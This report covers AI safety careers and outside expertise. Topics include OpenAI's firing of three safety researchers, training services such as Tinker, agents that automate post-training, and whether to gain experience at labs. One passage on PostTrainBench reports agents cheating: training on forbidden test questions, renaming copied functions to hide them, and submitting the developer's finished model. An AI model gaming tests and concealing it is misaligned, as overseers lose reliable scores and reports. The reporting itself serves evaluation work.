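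Whether a court will enforce a non-compete clause depends heavily on where the person works. California law makes almost all of them void, so an OpenAI employee in San Francisco can generally join Anthropic the next day. Google DeepMind is based in London, where courts will enforce a reasonable restriction, so the paid non-competes it reportedly uses may well be enforceable. Such a clause might not stop someone from joining AISI, since a government institute doesn't compete with Google for customers, but that depends on the wording.

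Former employees may keep quiet to protect their shares, even when the law allows them to speak. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and its paperwork said that anyone who refused could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, and said at the time that his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it wouldn't take anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. Those who keep their shares still have a financial reason to want the company to do well.

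Whistleblower laws protect only certain disclosures to certain people. Federal trade secret law lets someone reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but a dangerous decision isn't necessarily illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by protecting lab employees responsible for assessing or managing the gravest risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include nonprofits such as METR or Redwood Research, so an employee who takes the same concern to a researcher there can't count on the law's protection.

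### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang on 1 October. The Wall Street Journal's first report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited unnamed people who said the company suspected the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

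The Journal later published a fuller account, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information had claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research. According to Balesni, investigators named him as the suspected leaker. He denies passing any confidential information to The Information.

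Two of the researchers had work that involved talking to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from it first.

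The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak says it told him that he had dealt with a third party through unapproved channels. Balesni wrote that someone on his exit call accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had access for recruiting, and says she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

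All three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. In their letter, they also deny being the source for The Information and point out that the story damaged their efforts to get companies to cooperate. They say OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, because nobody there had handled anything like it before.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the company's research leaders say the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns but don't say what the further breach was. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and invited the company to write to him with any specific concerns.

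The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. OpenAI may be unable to describe a leak without repeating the secret, but it could also be using that to hide a weak case. Mowshowitz found that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, which mainly reflects how much they trusted OpenAI beforehand. Nobody disputes that some of the three used Signal, or that OpenAI hadn't approved it for this work. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI says using Signal wasn't the only reason.

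In a letter dated 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives described the three researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin reports that the lawmakers also asked exactly what the researchers had shared, and with whom. The three say they were doing their jobs, which included talking to outsiders, rather than blowing the whistle. A law that protects reports to a regulator might therefore not have helped them.

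OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner worked on safety, and Izmailov had spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo wrote in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it wasn't clear what information had leaked. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

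The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR signed its agreement with OpenAI the following month. Korbak also told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or to raise safety concerns. That is harder to check, but if it's true, nonprofits will learn less from friends inside OpenAI, whatever the three did or didn't share.

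Clearer rules would help employees on both sides of such conversations. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain named categories, so employees don't have to guess what they may share. Korbak has called for AI companies to set similar rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

### Can former employees judge the labs fairly?

People who join a safety organisation from a lab may bring the lab's view of what is normal. For example, OpenAI almost always starts a large training run with some problems unsolved. A former employee might see nothing odd in that, while someone without lab experience might ask whether any of the problems affect safety. Both reactions are useful, but an organisation staffed mostly by former lab employees may get only the first.

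They may also have friends at the lab, shares in it, or hopes of going back, as several people at Thinking Machines did.

Companies and politicians can easily dismiss a critic who has never worked at a lab. McCandlish's remark that outsiders struggle to judge the speed of progress may be true, but it is also a convenient reply to almost any criticism. A former employee can answer it from experience. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives". He got lawmakers' attention, although other people had been saying much the same thing for years.

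Current employees can face doubts about their credibility and limits on what they publish. Fortune reported in 2024 that Brundage left OpenAI partly because people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype, and partly because the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of very capable AI, and told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Former employees can speak more freely and still claim expertise, though critics may suspect them of holding a grudge.

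The individual cases don't suggest that former employees are generally reluctant to criticise the labs. METR, whose founder came from OpenAI, has said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't support its own conclusion. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI. But people who leave a lab in protest are likely to be unusually critical, and they are the ones who make the news. Someone who left on good terms and plans to return may behave quite differently.

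An evaluator can also be both critical of a lab and fair to it, and is more useful that way than one who always takes the same side. Mowshowitz quotes an outside commentator who said that Korbak, Balesni and Wang had pushed OpenAI to do better while defending it against criticism they thought was unfair or overblown.

A safety organisation can reduce the risk fairly easily by asking staff to declare or sell their shares, keeping people from assessing the team they used to work on, and having someone who has never worked at a lab question the conclusions. The last step is probably the easiest for a small nonprofit, which is likely to have plenty of such people.

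## Are AI systems and training services making the experience less scarce?

A group that can't hire an experienced training engineer can now pay a training service to do part of that engineer's work, or give the work to an AI agent. Both options have improved quickly since 2025, although they replace different skills.

### Renting the machinery

Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's start-up, sells access to a service called Tinker for fine-tuning open-weight models. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that the company schedules the jobs, assigns the GPUs and looks after checkpoints. The customer writes a Python program that calls four basic functions, which *Tinker*, an entry in a set of online notes, describes:

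- `forward_backward` runs the model on some text and calculates how each parameter should change.
- `optim_step` makes those changes.
- `sample` generates text from the current model.
- `save_state` saves a checkpoint.

For supervised fine-tuning, the customer's program sends a batch of examples to the first function, calls the second, and repeats. For RL, the program gets the model's attempts from `sample`, scores them with the customer's own code, and sends them back for training.

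| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Designing and pretraining the model | The original developer, such as Alibaba or Meta |
| Choosing a model from the supported list | Customer |
| Choosing data, writing RL tasks and scoring attempts | Customer |
| Choosing the learning method and its settings | Customer |
| Splitting the model across GPUs and replacing failed ones | Thinking Machines |
| Deciding whether the result means anything | Customer |

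The largest model Tinker supported at launch had 235 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, the parameters take up 470 GB, so storing them would require six 80 GB GPUs before any training began. The typical academic in the 2024 survey could use four GPUs. With Tinker, the same academic can switch from a small model to the largest by changing one line of code. According to Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*, Thinking Machines charges per million tokens and lets customers download the models they tune. Researchers can therefore study a model's internals afterwards, or keep using it if the service closes.

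Training services still leave some engineering to the user. Nous Research, which builds open models, wanted to use Tinker with Atropos, its framework for RL tasks. It had to write a layer that passed the model's attempts between the two systems, and it redesigned that layer once. Someone who has never written an RL program would probably struggle with this, though it doesn't require experience with large clusters.

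Little seems to be published about safety experiments on Tinker. The blog joshuaberkowitz.us lists Redwood Research among the early users. Redwood fine-tuned Qwen3-32B for work on AI control, the study of how to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Tinker would suit other small fine-tuning experiments, such as deliberately producing reward hacking or testing a safeguard.

Thinking Machines' training service wouldn't have been enough for the "Deep Ignorance" study, which needed its own pretraining runs. Customers also learn nothing about handling failed machines, because the company does that for them. People running small experiments therefore need less of this experience, but the service doesn't help more people gain it.

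### AI agents that improve training code

An AI agent can do some of the work that Tinker leaves to the customer. The most striking figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and all of them are the company's own.

Before each release, Anthropic gives its new model code that trains a small AI model and has it make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

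This doesn't mean that Claude could make a frontier run 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and some arithmetic shows how much room there must have been. Competent teams already use about 40% of their chips' theoretical speed, so even perfect code could speed up such a run by only

1 ÷ 0.40 = 2.5 times

on the same chips doing the same calculations. The comparison between models is more informative than the 52 itself. The task also has a fixed goal and an automatic check, and so covers only a small part of a training engineer's work.

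Another of Anthropic's examples is closer to the fault diagnosis that people learn on large runs. A routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little background, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks it would normally have taken two to three days. The example is a single success that the company chose to publish, but finding this kind of bug used to require somebody with experience.

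Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, then asked several models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, five months earlier, was 51%. In another 127 cases, where the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So an agent may give a stuck researcher a useful second opinion but be a poor replacement for a researcher who is making good choices.

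### A public test of post-training

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's tests, but they can run *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). It gives each agent a pretrained model, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. The agent gets no starter code or training data. The benchmark uses four models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and seven tests covering maths, science, coding, tool use, writing and health advice, for a total of 28 combinations.

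The overall score is an average in which each test has the weight

w = 1 ÷ (official score − base score)

The official score is the score of the version that the model's developer post-trained, and the base score is the score of the model before post-training. Tests on which scores are hard to improve count for more. AIME, a maths competition, counts about three times as much as the test of tool use.

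The best agent in March 2026, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, scored 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the base models and 51.1 for the official versions. Much of the gain over the base models was easy to get. The base models scored low partly because they gave answers in the wrong format, and they reached 18.1 without any training when they were shown a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

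Two papers from November 2026 report higher scores. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Chinese universities and Alibaba, describes a multi-agent system built on the open-weight model GLM-5.2. One agent plans from a library of more than 300 research papers, and the system changes only one part of the training recipe at a time. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter open-weight model on 324 successful sessions by stronger models, which taught it to do post-training.

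| What did the post-training | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base models) | Rank and colleagues | 7.5 |
| Nothing, but with worked examples | Rank and colleagues | 18.1 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Rank and colleagues | 23.2 |
| The 35-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning | Gao and colleagues | 30.0 |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.2 | *TrainExplorer* | 31.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | *TrainExplorer* | 36.2 |
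| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with written guidance | Gao and colleagues | 36.4 |
| The TrainExplorer system with GLM-5.2 | *TrainExplorer* | 39.0 |
| The developers' own teams | Rank and colleagues | 51.1 |

The best agents closed 15% of the gap to the developers' teams in March and 63% in November, measured from the 18.1 that worked examples achieve. Small differences in the table don't mean much, because the groups used different software and Gao and colleagues had a weaker GPU. The agents also had an easier job than the developers, because an agent produces a separate specialist model for each test, while an official model has to handle all seven tests and much else. This is how TrainExplorer could score 92 on tool use, against 85 for the official models, but only 11 on AIME, against their 29.

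The open-weight results are good news for outsiders. GLM-5.2 gained 7.3 points from working within the TrainExplorer system instead of Claude Code, and finished ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked without TrainExplorer. In a trial on the smallest model, dropping the rule about changing one thing at a time, which human teams also follow, lowered the score by 3.6 points. Once someone has built such a habit into software, a group with no training engineer can benefit from it too.

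The agents still make beginners' mistakes. In one run, Opus 4.5 started training on about 203,000 examples, then ran out of time at 38% after nearly six hours. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, but had already used more than half of its ten hours. An experienced engineer would have timed a few steps first. Gao and colleagues checked 100 sessions and found 23 in which the trained model failed to stop at the end of an answer, because the agent had mishandled the marker that ends it. Another 22 used too little data. After the researchers added written advice about such mistakes, a new set of 100 sessions had 14 with the marker mistake and 3 with too little data.

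A one-GPU test doesn't show how an agent would manage a job on thousands of chips. A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* claims that the lab's agents have post-trained 120- and 550-billion-parameter models from start to finish. The lab calls these runs "infrastructure evidence only" because there is no public human result to compare them with. The lab's competitive result is for one 30-billion-parameter model on one benchmark.

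### Where the agents still need people

OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But by OpenAI's own measurements, over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This figure leaves out failed tasks, so the agents must have completed less than half of all such tasks alone. They also had OpenAI's researchers available to step in.

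Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work, whose original authors had the expertise to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and newer models may do better. Still, this independent evidence fits with Anthropic's view that people remain well ahead at choosing goals and judging results.

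In both cases, someone qualified was there to reject the result. A nonprofit that uses AI agents because it has no training expert might have published the result.

Cheating makes this worse. PostTrainBench forbids training on the test questions, and the agents often mentioned this rule in their notes. Yet an AI judge flagged Opus 4.6 for breaking it in 12 of 84 runs. In one run, the agent copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, apparently to hide where they came from. Another agent, running on Kimi K2.5, gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model. A careful programmer could catch many of these cases by reading the agents' scripts, since the agents described the cheating in some of the code comments, but would find it harder to spot an experiment that follows all the rules and measures the wrong thing.

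### Who gains more?

Agents may help small nonprofits most, because they have the fewest engineers. In one encouraging example from Anthropic's own research, a group of Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers achieved 23% of the possible improvement in about a week. The agents achieved 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and the compute cost roughly $18,000. Many nonprofits could afford that, and it's far less than a year's salary for a training engineer. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models. A nonprofit could have paid for the experiment, but it couldn't have discovered the transfer problem without access to those models.

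Labs can use stronger agents before releasing them, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. They also have records of their engineers solving problems on very large clusters. If 324 sessions could raise a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 13.1 to 30.0, a lab could probably teach its agents a great deal from those records, which it has no reason to share.

Compute may matter most, because when agents do the engineering quickly, waiting for experiments takes up a larger share of a project's time. A group with fewer chips waits longer. As an invented example, suppose a project needs six weeks of engineering and two weeks of decisions and checking, and its experiments take two weeks on a lab's chips and eight on a nonprofit's. Suppose also that agents make the engineering ten times as fast.

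| | Without agents | With agents | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 weeks | 0.6 + 2 + 2 = 4.6 weeks | 2.2 times |
| Nonprofit | 6 + 2 + 8 = 16 weeks | 0.6 + 2 + 8 = 10.6 weeks | 1.5 times |

The lab's lead grows even though both groups use the same agents. But the table only covers the case where the nonprofit already had someone to do the six weeks of engineering. If it didn't, agents let it do a project it would otherwise have had to give up, and speed-up figures don't measure that benefit.

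Whether a group outside the labs needs to keep up with them depends on its work. A nonprofit testing whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning doesn't need to, and a result in 10.6 weeks is much better than none. But an evaluator trying to keep up with a lab's newest models is worse off if the lab speeds up more than the evaluator does. METR's finding that benchmark progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, suggests that evaluators already face this problem. There is no comparable measurement for nonprofits.

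On present evidence, the labs are probably gaining more overall than outsiders, whose largest gains are in small post-training experiments. Outsiders now have less need for people who can write and run training code and more need for people who can tell when an agent's result is wrong. Anthropic has noticed a similar shift in its own work, where human code review has become a bottleneck. A nonprofit might need only a few days a month from an experienced engineer, who would read the agents' scripts and the trained models' outputs and ask for one or two experiments to be repeated.

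## Should people who want to work on safety get this experience at a lab first?

Most engineers who could give a nonprofit a few days' help a month learned to train models at a lab. Someone early in their career could join a lab, help train its models for a few years, and then take that experience to a safety organisation. People who worry about AI risk disagree sharply about whether this is a good plan.

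### The dispute

The best-known advice is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). The careers organisation rewrote the article in August 2024, explaining that events since the first version had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs (Koehler, 2024). Its recommendation is still "it's complicated". It rates the labs among the best places to gain career capital (the skills, contacts and reputation that make a person more useful later), but warns that most jobs there mainly help the company build powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe.

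Bilal Chughtai collected the arguments in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* before starting on a lab's safety team. He says that people listen to former lab employees, and that safety work is easier to apply to a real model when the person doing it works at the lab. He is less hopeful about changing a company's priorities from within. Several senior safety staff tried to do this at OpenAI, lost confidence in its leaders and left in spring 2024.

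In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he joined Anthropic to help decide what character its Claude models should have, after about seven years studying AI risk for a philanthropic funder. He expected to learn a lot even if he didn't stay. He also wrote that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for preventing this. One commenter thought the post read like a full argument for turning the job down.

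Others think nobody should take these jobs. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* says the answer is always "No", because the labs mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and no lab is on track to make those machines safe. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* extends the objection to the labs' safety teams. It argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also make the models easier to sell, and that a researcher who demonstrates a dangerous ability may give a colleague the idea of building it.

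People who want experience of frontier-scale training would learn the most by helping to make models larger, with more compute and data, but 80,000 Hours thinks this work probably does the most to speed up dangerous AI. In the table, the middle column is a judgement, and the last column summarises the 2024 advice.

| Job at a lab | What it probably teaches about training | 80,000 Hours' view |
|---|---|---|
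| Pretraining or scaling engineer | The most | Avoid it, unless the company's leaders have earned a lot of trust |
| Post-training engineer | A lot about fine-tuning and RL | Less likely than scaling to speed up dangerous AI |
| Engineer who builds safety measures into models | Some post-training, on a production codebase | Can be among the best jobs for reducing risk |
| Alignment or interpretability researcher | How to run experiments, often on models that colleagues trained | The same |
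| Security or policy specialist | Little | The same |

The advice in the second row is out of date. 80,000 Hours published it a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and RL has since become a much larger part of training. A post-training job today probably teaches more, and speeds up AI progress more, than the guide implies.

### Does a safety job teach people to train models?

A safety job may teach very little about large training runs. According to MATS Research, implementation roles, in which people build safety measures into products, go mostly to employees who already know the company's systems. Outsiders are more likely to get research roles. To get an implementation role, they might first have to work as ordinary engineers, which is the kind of work the critics object to.

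Commenters on Chughtai's post disagree about how much research roles teach. One, who describes working at a lab, says the lab's software lets people run bigger experiments than they could elsewhere but makes small ones more annoying. This commenter thinks avoiding the company's software as much as possible is often the most productive approach. Another replies that researchers at labs can also run many more small experiments, because each has so much compute. By comparison, some teams at Microsoft had the equivalent of about two V100s, an older data-centre GPU.

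Running many experiments is good practice for judging results, which is a lasting skill, but it doesn't teach anyone to keep 100,000 chips working. Nobody seems to have surveyed safety staff about how often they take part in a large training run, so a candidate would have to ask, for example, whether the team launches its own training jobs and whether its members can see the records of the main run.

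The other benefits depend less on the job. Carlsmith can gain credibility and learn how Anthropic makes decisions without ever touching a cluster.

### Do people leave again?

The only retention figures cover employees in general. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, measured how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people kept leaving at the same rate, half of recruits would be gone after about six years at Anthropic and three and a half at OpenAI. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to assess because the companies are so small and young.

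Many people who leave a lab go to another one. Fortune (2026) reports data from Zeki, a talent-tracking firm, on researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months. Anthropic hired 25% of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. The other 40% includes everyone who went to a start-up, another large company, a university, a nonprofit or a government.

Combining the two sources gives a rough upper limit for DeepMind. If 22% of recruits leave within two years and at most 40% of those avoid the three rival labs, then

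0.22 × 0.40 ≈ 0.09

or about nine in every hundred recruits. The number who reach public-interest work must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. This calculation mixes different years and different groups of staff, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

It also can't show what people intended. Someone who stayed may have joined to build a career there, and someone who resigned in protest may have meant to stay for decades. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that resignations had decimated the OpenAI researchers who worked on the safety of very capable AI, but that doesn't show that any of them had planned to leave. Founders such as METR's Beth Barnes show that people can leave a lab and do valuable work outside. To know how often the plan succeeds, somebody would have to ask new recruits about their intentions and check again a few years later.

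Some of them will probably change their minds. Employees receive their shares gradually, which rewards staying, and a high salary is easy to get used to. Chughtai expects people's views to drift towards those of the colleagues they talk to every day, possibly without their noticing. The drift is hard to guard against because it could also make their views more accurate. Carlsmith accepts this, and won't promise that he'll never come to agree with Anthropic's staff. He plans to keep in touch with people who hold other views, and to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave even if his Anthropic shares lost value.

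Even people who leave a lab on schedule may reach safety work too late. Someone who joins a lab in early 2027 and stays three years won't reach a safety organisation until 2030, two years after Illinois's audits are due to begin. 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (2026) makes the general point that people should weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks. A recent graduate has little to contribute immediately and may gain a lot from three years at a lab, but a senior engineer who could help an evaluator next month has much less reason to wait.

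### How much does one engineer speed up a lab?

The only estimate of this harm seems to be a rough one from an anonymous adviser, in a note to the 80,000 Hours guide. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person increases the workforce by about 1/6,000. The adviser concludes that the harm is small compared with the good the same person could later do for safety.

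If progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, and N people are, then one more person's year of work brings progress forward by about

365 days ÷ N

The result depends mostly on who is counted. Most NeurIPS authors are not involved in frontier training. The table also gives a rough range of 200 to 2,250 people for the combined training teams of all companies that train large models.

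| People whose work counts | Progress brought forward by one person's year of work |
|---|---|
| 6,000 (authors at NeurIPS 2021) | 1.5 hours |
| 2,250 (training teams, high estimate) | 4 hours |
| 200 (training teams, low estimate) | 1.8 days |

All three figures could be too low for an exceptional recruit, but they could also be too high. Progress also depends on chips, and experiments often have to wait for earlier ones, as Nick Joseph said of Anthropic, so an extra engineer adds less than an average share. The lab would also hire somebody else if the engineer declined. 80,000 Hours gives this last point little weight. A company that offers someone a job presumably thinks they are better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that talent is scarce. One commenter on Chughtai's post sees replacement as a reason to take the job, because someone who cares less about safety would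 take it if a safety-minded person declined. This is a decent argument for taking a safety role, where caring about safety affects the work, but a weak one for pretraining, where the run goes much the same either way.

People can also agree on the number and draw opposite conclusions from it. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by one percentage point. Using up 1.8 days of that year would then raise the chance by about 1 in 20,000. That is a negligible share of the total risk, but an appalling risk for one person to impose on everyone else. The adviser weighs it against the good the person might do later, while a critic asks whether anyone is entitled to make that trade. 80,000 Hours doesn't completely reject the adviser's reasoning, but is wary of it because it could excuse almost anything.

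Moving faster could even help in some circumstances, because if research slows while chips keep accumulating, later progress may come in a more sudden burst. Safety research could also do some harm. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made models easier to control but arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but nobody has measured either effect.

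Joining a pretraining team for the experience therefore makes sense for only a few people. Surveys of employers suggest that most safety jobs outside labs don't require it. Even at AI companies, nearly half the positions on 80,000 Hours' job board called for information security skills, according to an analysis cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. The experience would most help people who want to judge labs' claims about how they train their models, or to lead a training project elsewhere. If new laws create auditors to check those claims, 5 to 30 people with this experience might be enough. Someone might still join a lab for influence or for access to its models, but those reasons call for different jobs.

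### Should the know-how spread?

A few dozen experienced people outside the labs would noticeably strengthen scrutiny of them. Chughtai points out that external organisations can openly challenge a lab's position, for example by arguing that releasing a particular model was dangerous. He expects this to matter more as the profits from unsafe releases grow. He also says that most promising safety research programmes started outside the labs, which adopted them later. AI control, for instance, came from Redwood Research.

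Concentrating safety people at one company also has costs for the safety community. Carlsmith lists groupthink, a reluctance to criticise Anthropic, and too much dependence on a company that might go wrong. He joined Anthropic anyway, and says he is "biting the bullet" on making the problem slightly worse.

The argument for limiting who gets this experience is that the same knowledge helps people build dangerous models. If only a few companies can train such models, governments have only a few companies to watch. Each engineer who learns the whole process could later work for a careless start-up or a hostile state, even if they learned it to work on safety.

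In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the classic argument that a dangerous skill can fade. They concluded from the history of the bomb's spread and the recollections of its designers that designing a nuclear weapon depends partly on tacit knowledge. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. A country that wanted them back would still have the documents, but its task would be more like inventing the bomb again than copying it.

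Gusterson (2005) describes a partial version of this at the American weapons laboratories, which were training new scientists through simulations because they could no longer test the devices. Even replacing one glue in an ageing weapon could frighten a design team, because they couldn't be sure the weapon would still work.

The obvious objection is that capable people can reinvent things. Nautilus describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of weapons to design a bomb from unclassified material. They produced a credible design, but they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and nobody asked them to build one. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of Mackenzie and Spinardi's argument, itself lists five countries that mastered the bomb after the United States, each with the resources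 of a state.

Jonathan Schell, who wrote about nuclear disarmament, argued that humanity can't erase the knowledge of how to make the bomb. Christopher Ford, an arms-control specialist quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, agreed that this may be true but thought relearning the skill after a long break could be "terribly hard". These positions are compatible, since even a temporary delay can be valuable.

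Know-how is also only one of several things needed to build a nuclear weapon. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists others, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a test site. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a much larger system of materials, institutions and attitudes.

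In AI, chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium. An evaluator who knows how to train a frontier model can't build one with eight GPUs, whereas a company that has 100,000 chips but lacks experienced staff can hire them or teach itself, as DeepSeek did. Withholding know-how from nonprofits and universities therefore prevents little on its own. The danger would come from people who later join a new company with a large cluster, but such a company could already try to hire from the labs.

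The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails in two other ways. First, MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies only if design work stops, but the labs start new training runs every year and have customers paying for the results. Second, a finished AI model is a computer file, so people can copy it in a way they can't copy a bomb. According to Physics Today, MacKenzie and Spinardi define explicit knowledge as information that people can store, copy and transfer impersonally, for example in a computer file. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, gets the product of the trainers' skill without having to learn that skill.

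Their argument would become much more relevant if governments agreed to halt frontier training. Some teams would disperse, and after a few years the remaining engineers might struggle to restart a very large run, especially on newer hardware. That would make the halt harder to break, but it would also leave inspectors with fewer people who could recognize a secret run, so a treaty would have to preserve some expertise deliberately. AI agents could weaken the effect, because the skill would remain in the software after people had forgotten it.

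Evaluators and companies trying to catch up may need different knowledge. An evaluator mostly needs to know what records a training run produces, what can go wrong, and which explanations are implausible. A company trying to catch up would gain more from an unpublished method that reduces the compute a model needs. The two kinds of knowledge overlap, and a good engineer has both, but a programme can teach the first without revealing the second. This makes a good case for spreading what evaluators need to know, but a much weaker one for publishing everything a lab knows about building models.

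### Options between joining a lab and staying away

A government or nonprofit could send staff to a lab for a fixed period, pay a team to train models, or do a joint study with a lab. MATS Research's interviewees suggested a smaller step, having fellows share a computing cluster and contribute to one large codebase. The table compares what each option would probably teach.

| Option | What participants would learn | What they would miss |
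|---|---|---|
| Secondment to a lab's training team | How the lab runs a frontier-scale job and decides what to do when it goes wrong | The freedom to discuss or publish most of it |
| Publicly funded training team | The whole process, from choosing data to post-training | Faults and decisions that occur only at frontier scale |
| Joint project with a lab | How to design a training experiment, and how experienced people judge the results | The daily running of the job, if the lab's staff handle it |
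| Shared cluster and codebase for fellows | How to work on a large codebase with other engineers | Responsibility for an expensive run |

In a secondment, the employee would stay on the institute's payroll and receive no shares in the lab, which removes some of the usual reasons for staying at the lab. How much they learned would depend largely on the length of the secondment. OpenAI began preparing for GPT-4.5 about a year before the run started, and frontier runs now seem to take at least three months. A six-month visitor could easily see only one stage, and seeing a model through from the first experiments would take 15 months or more.

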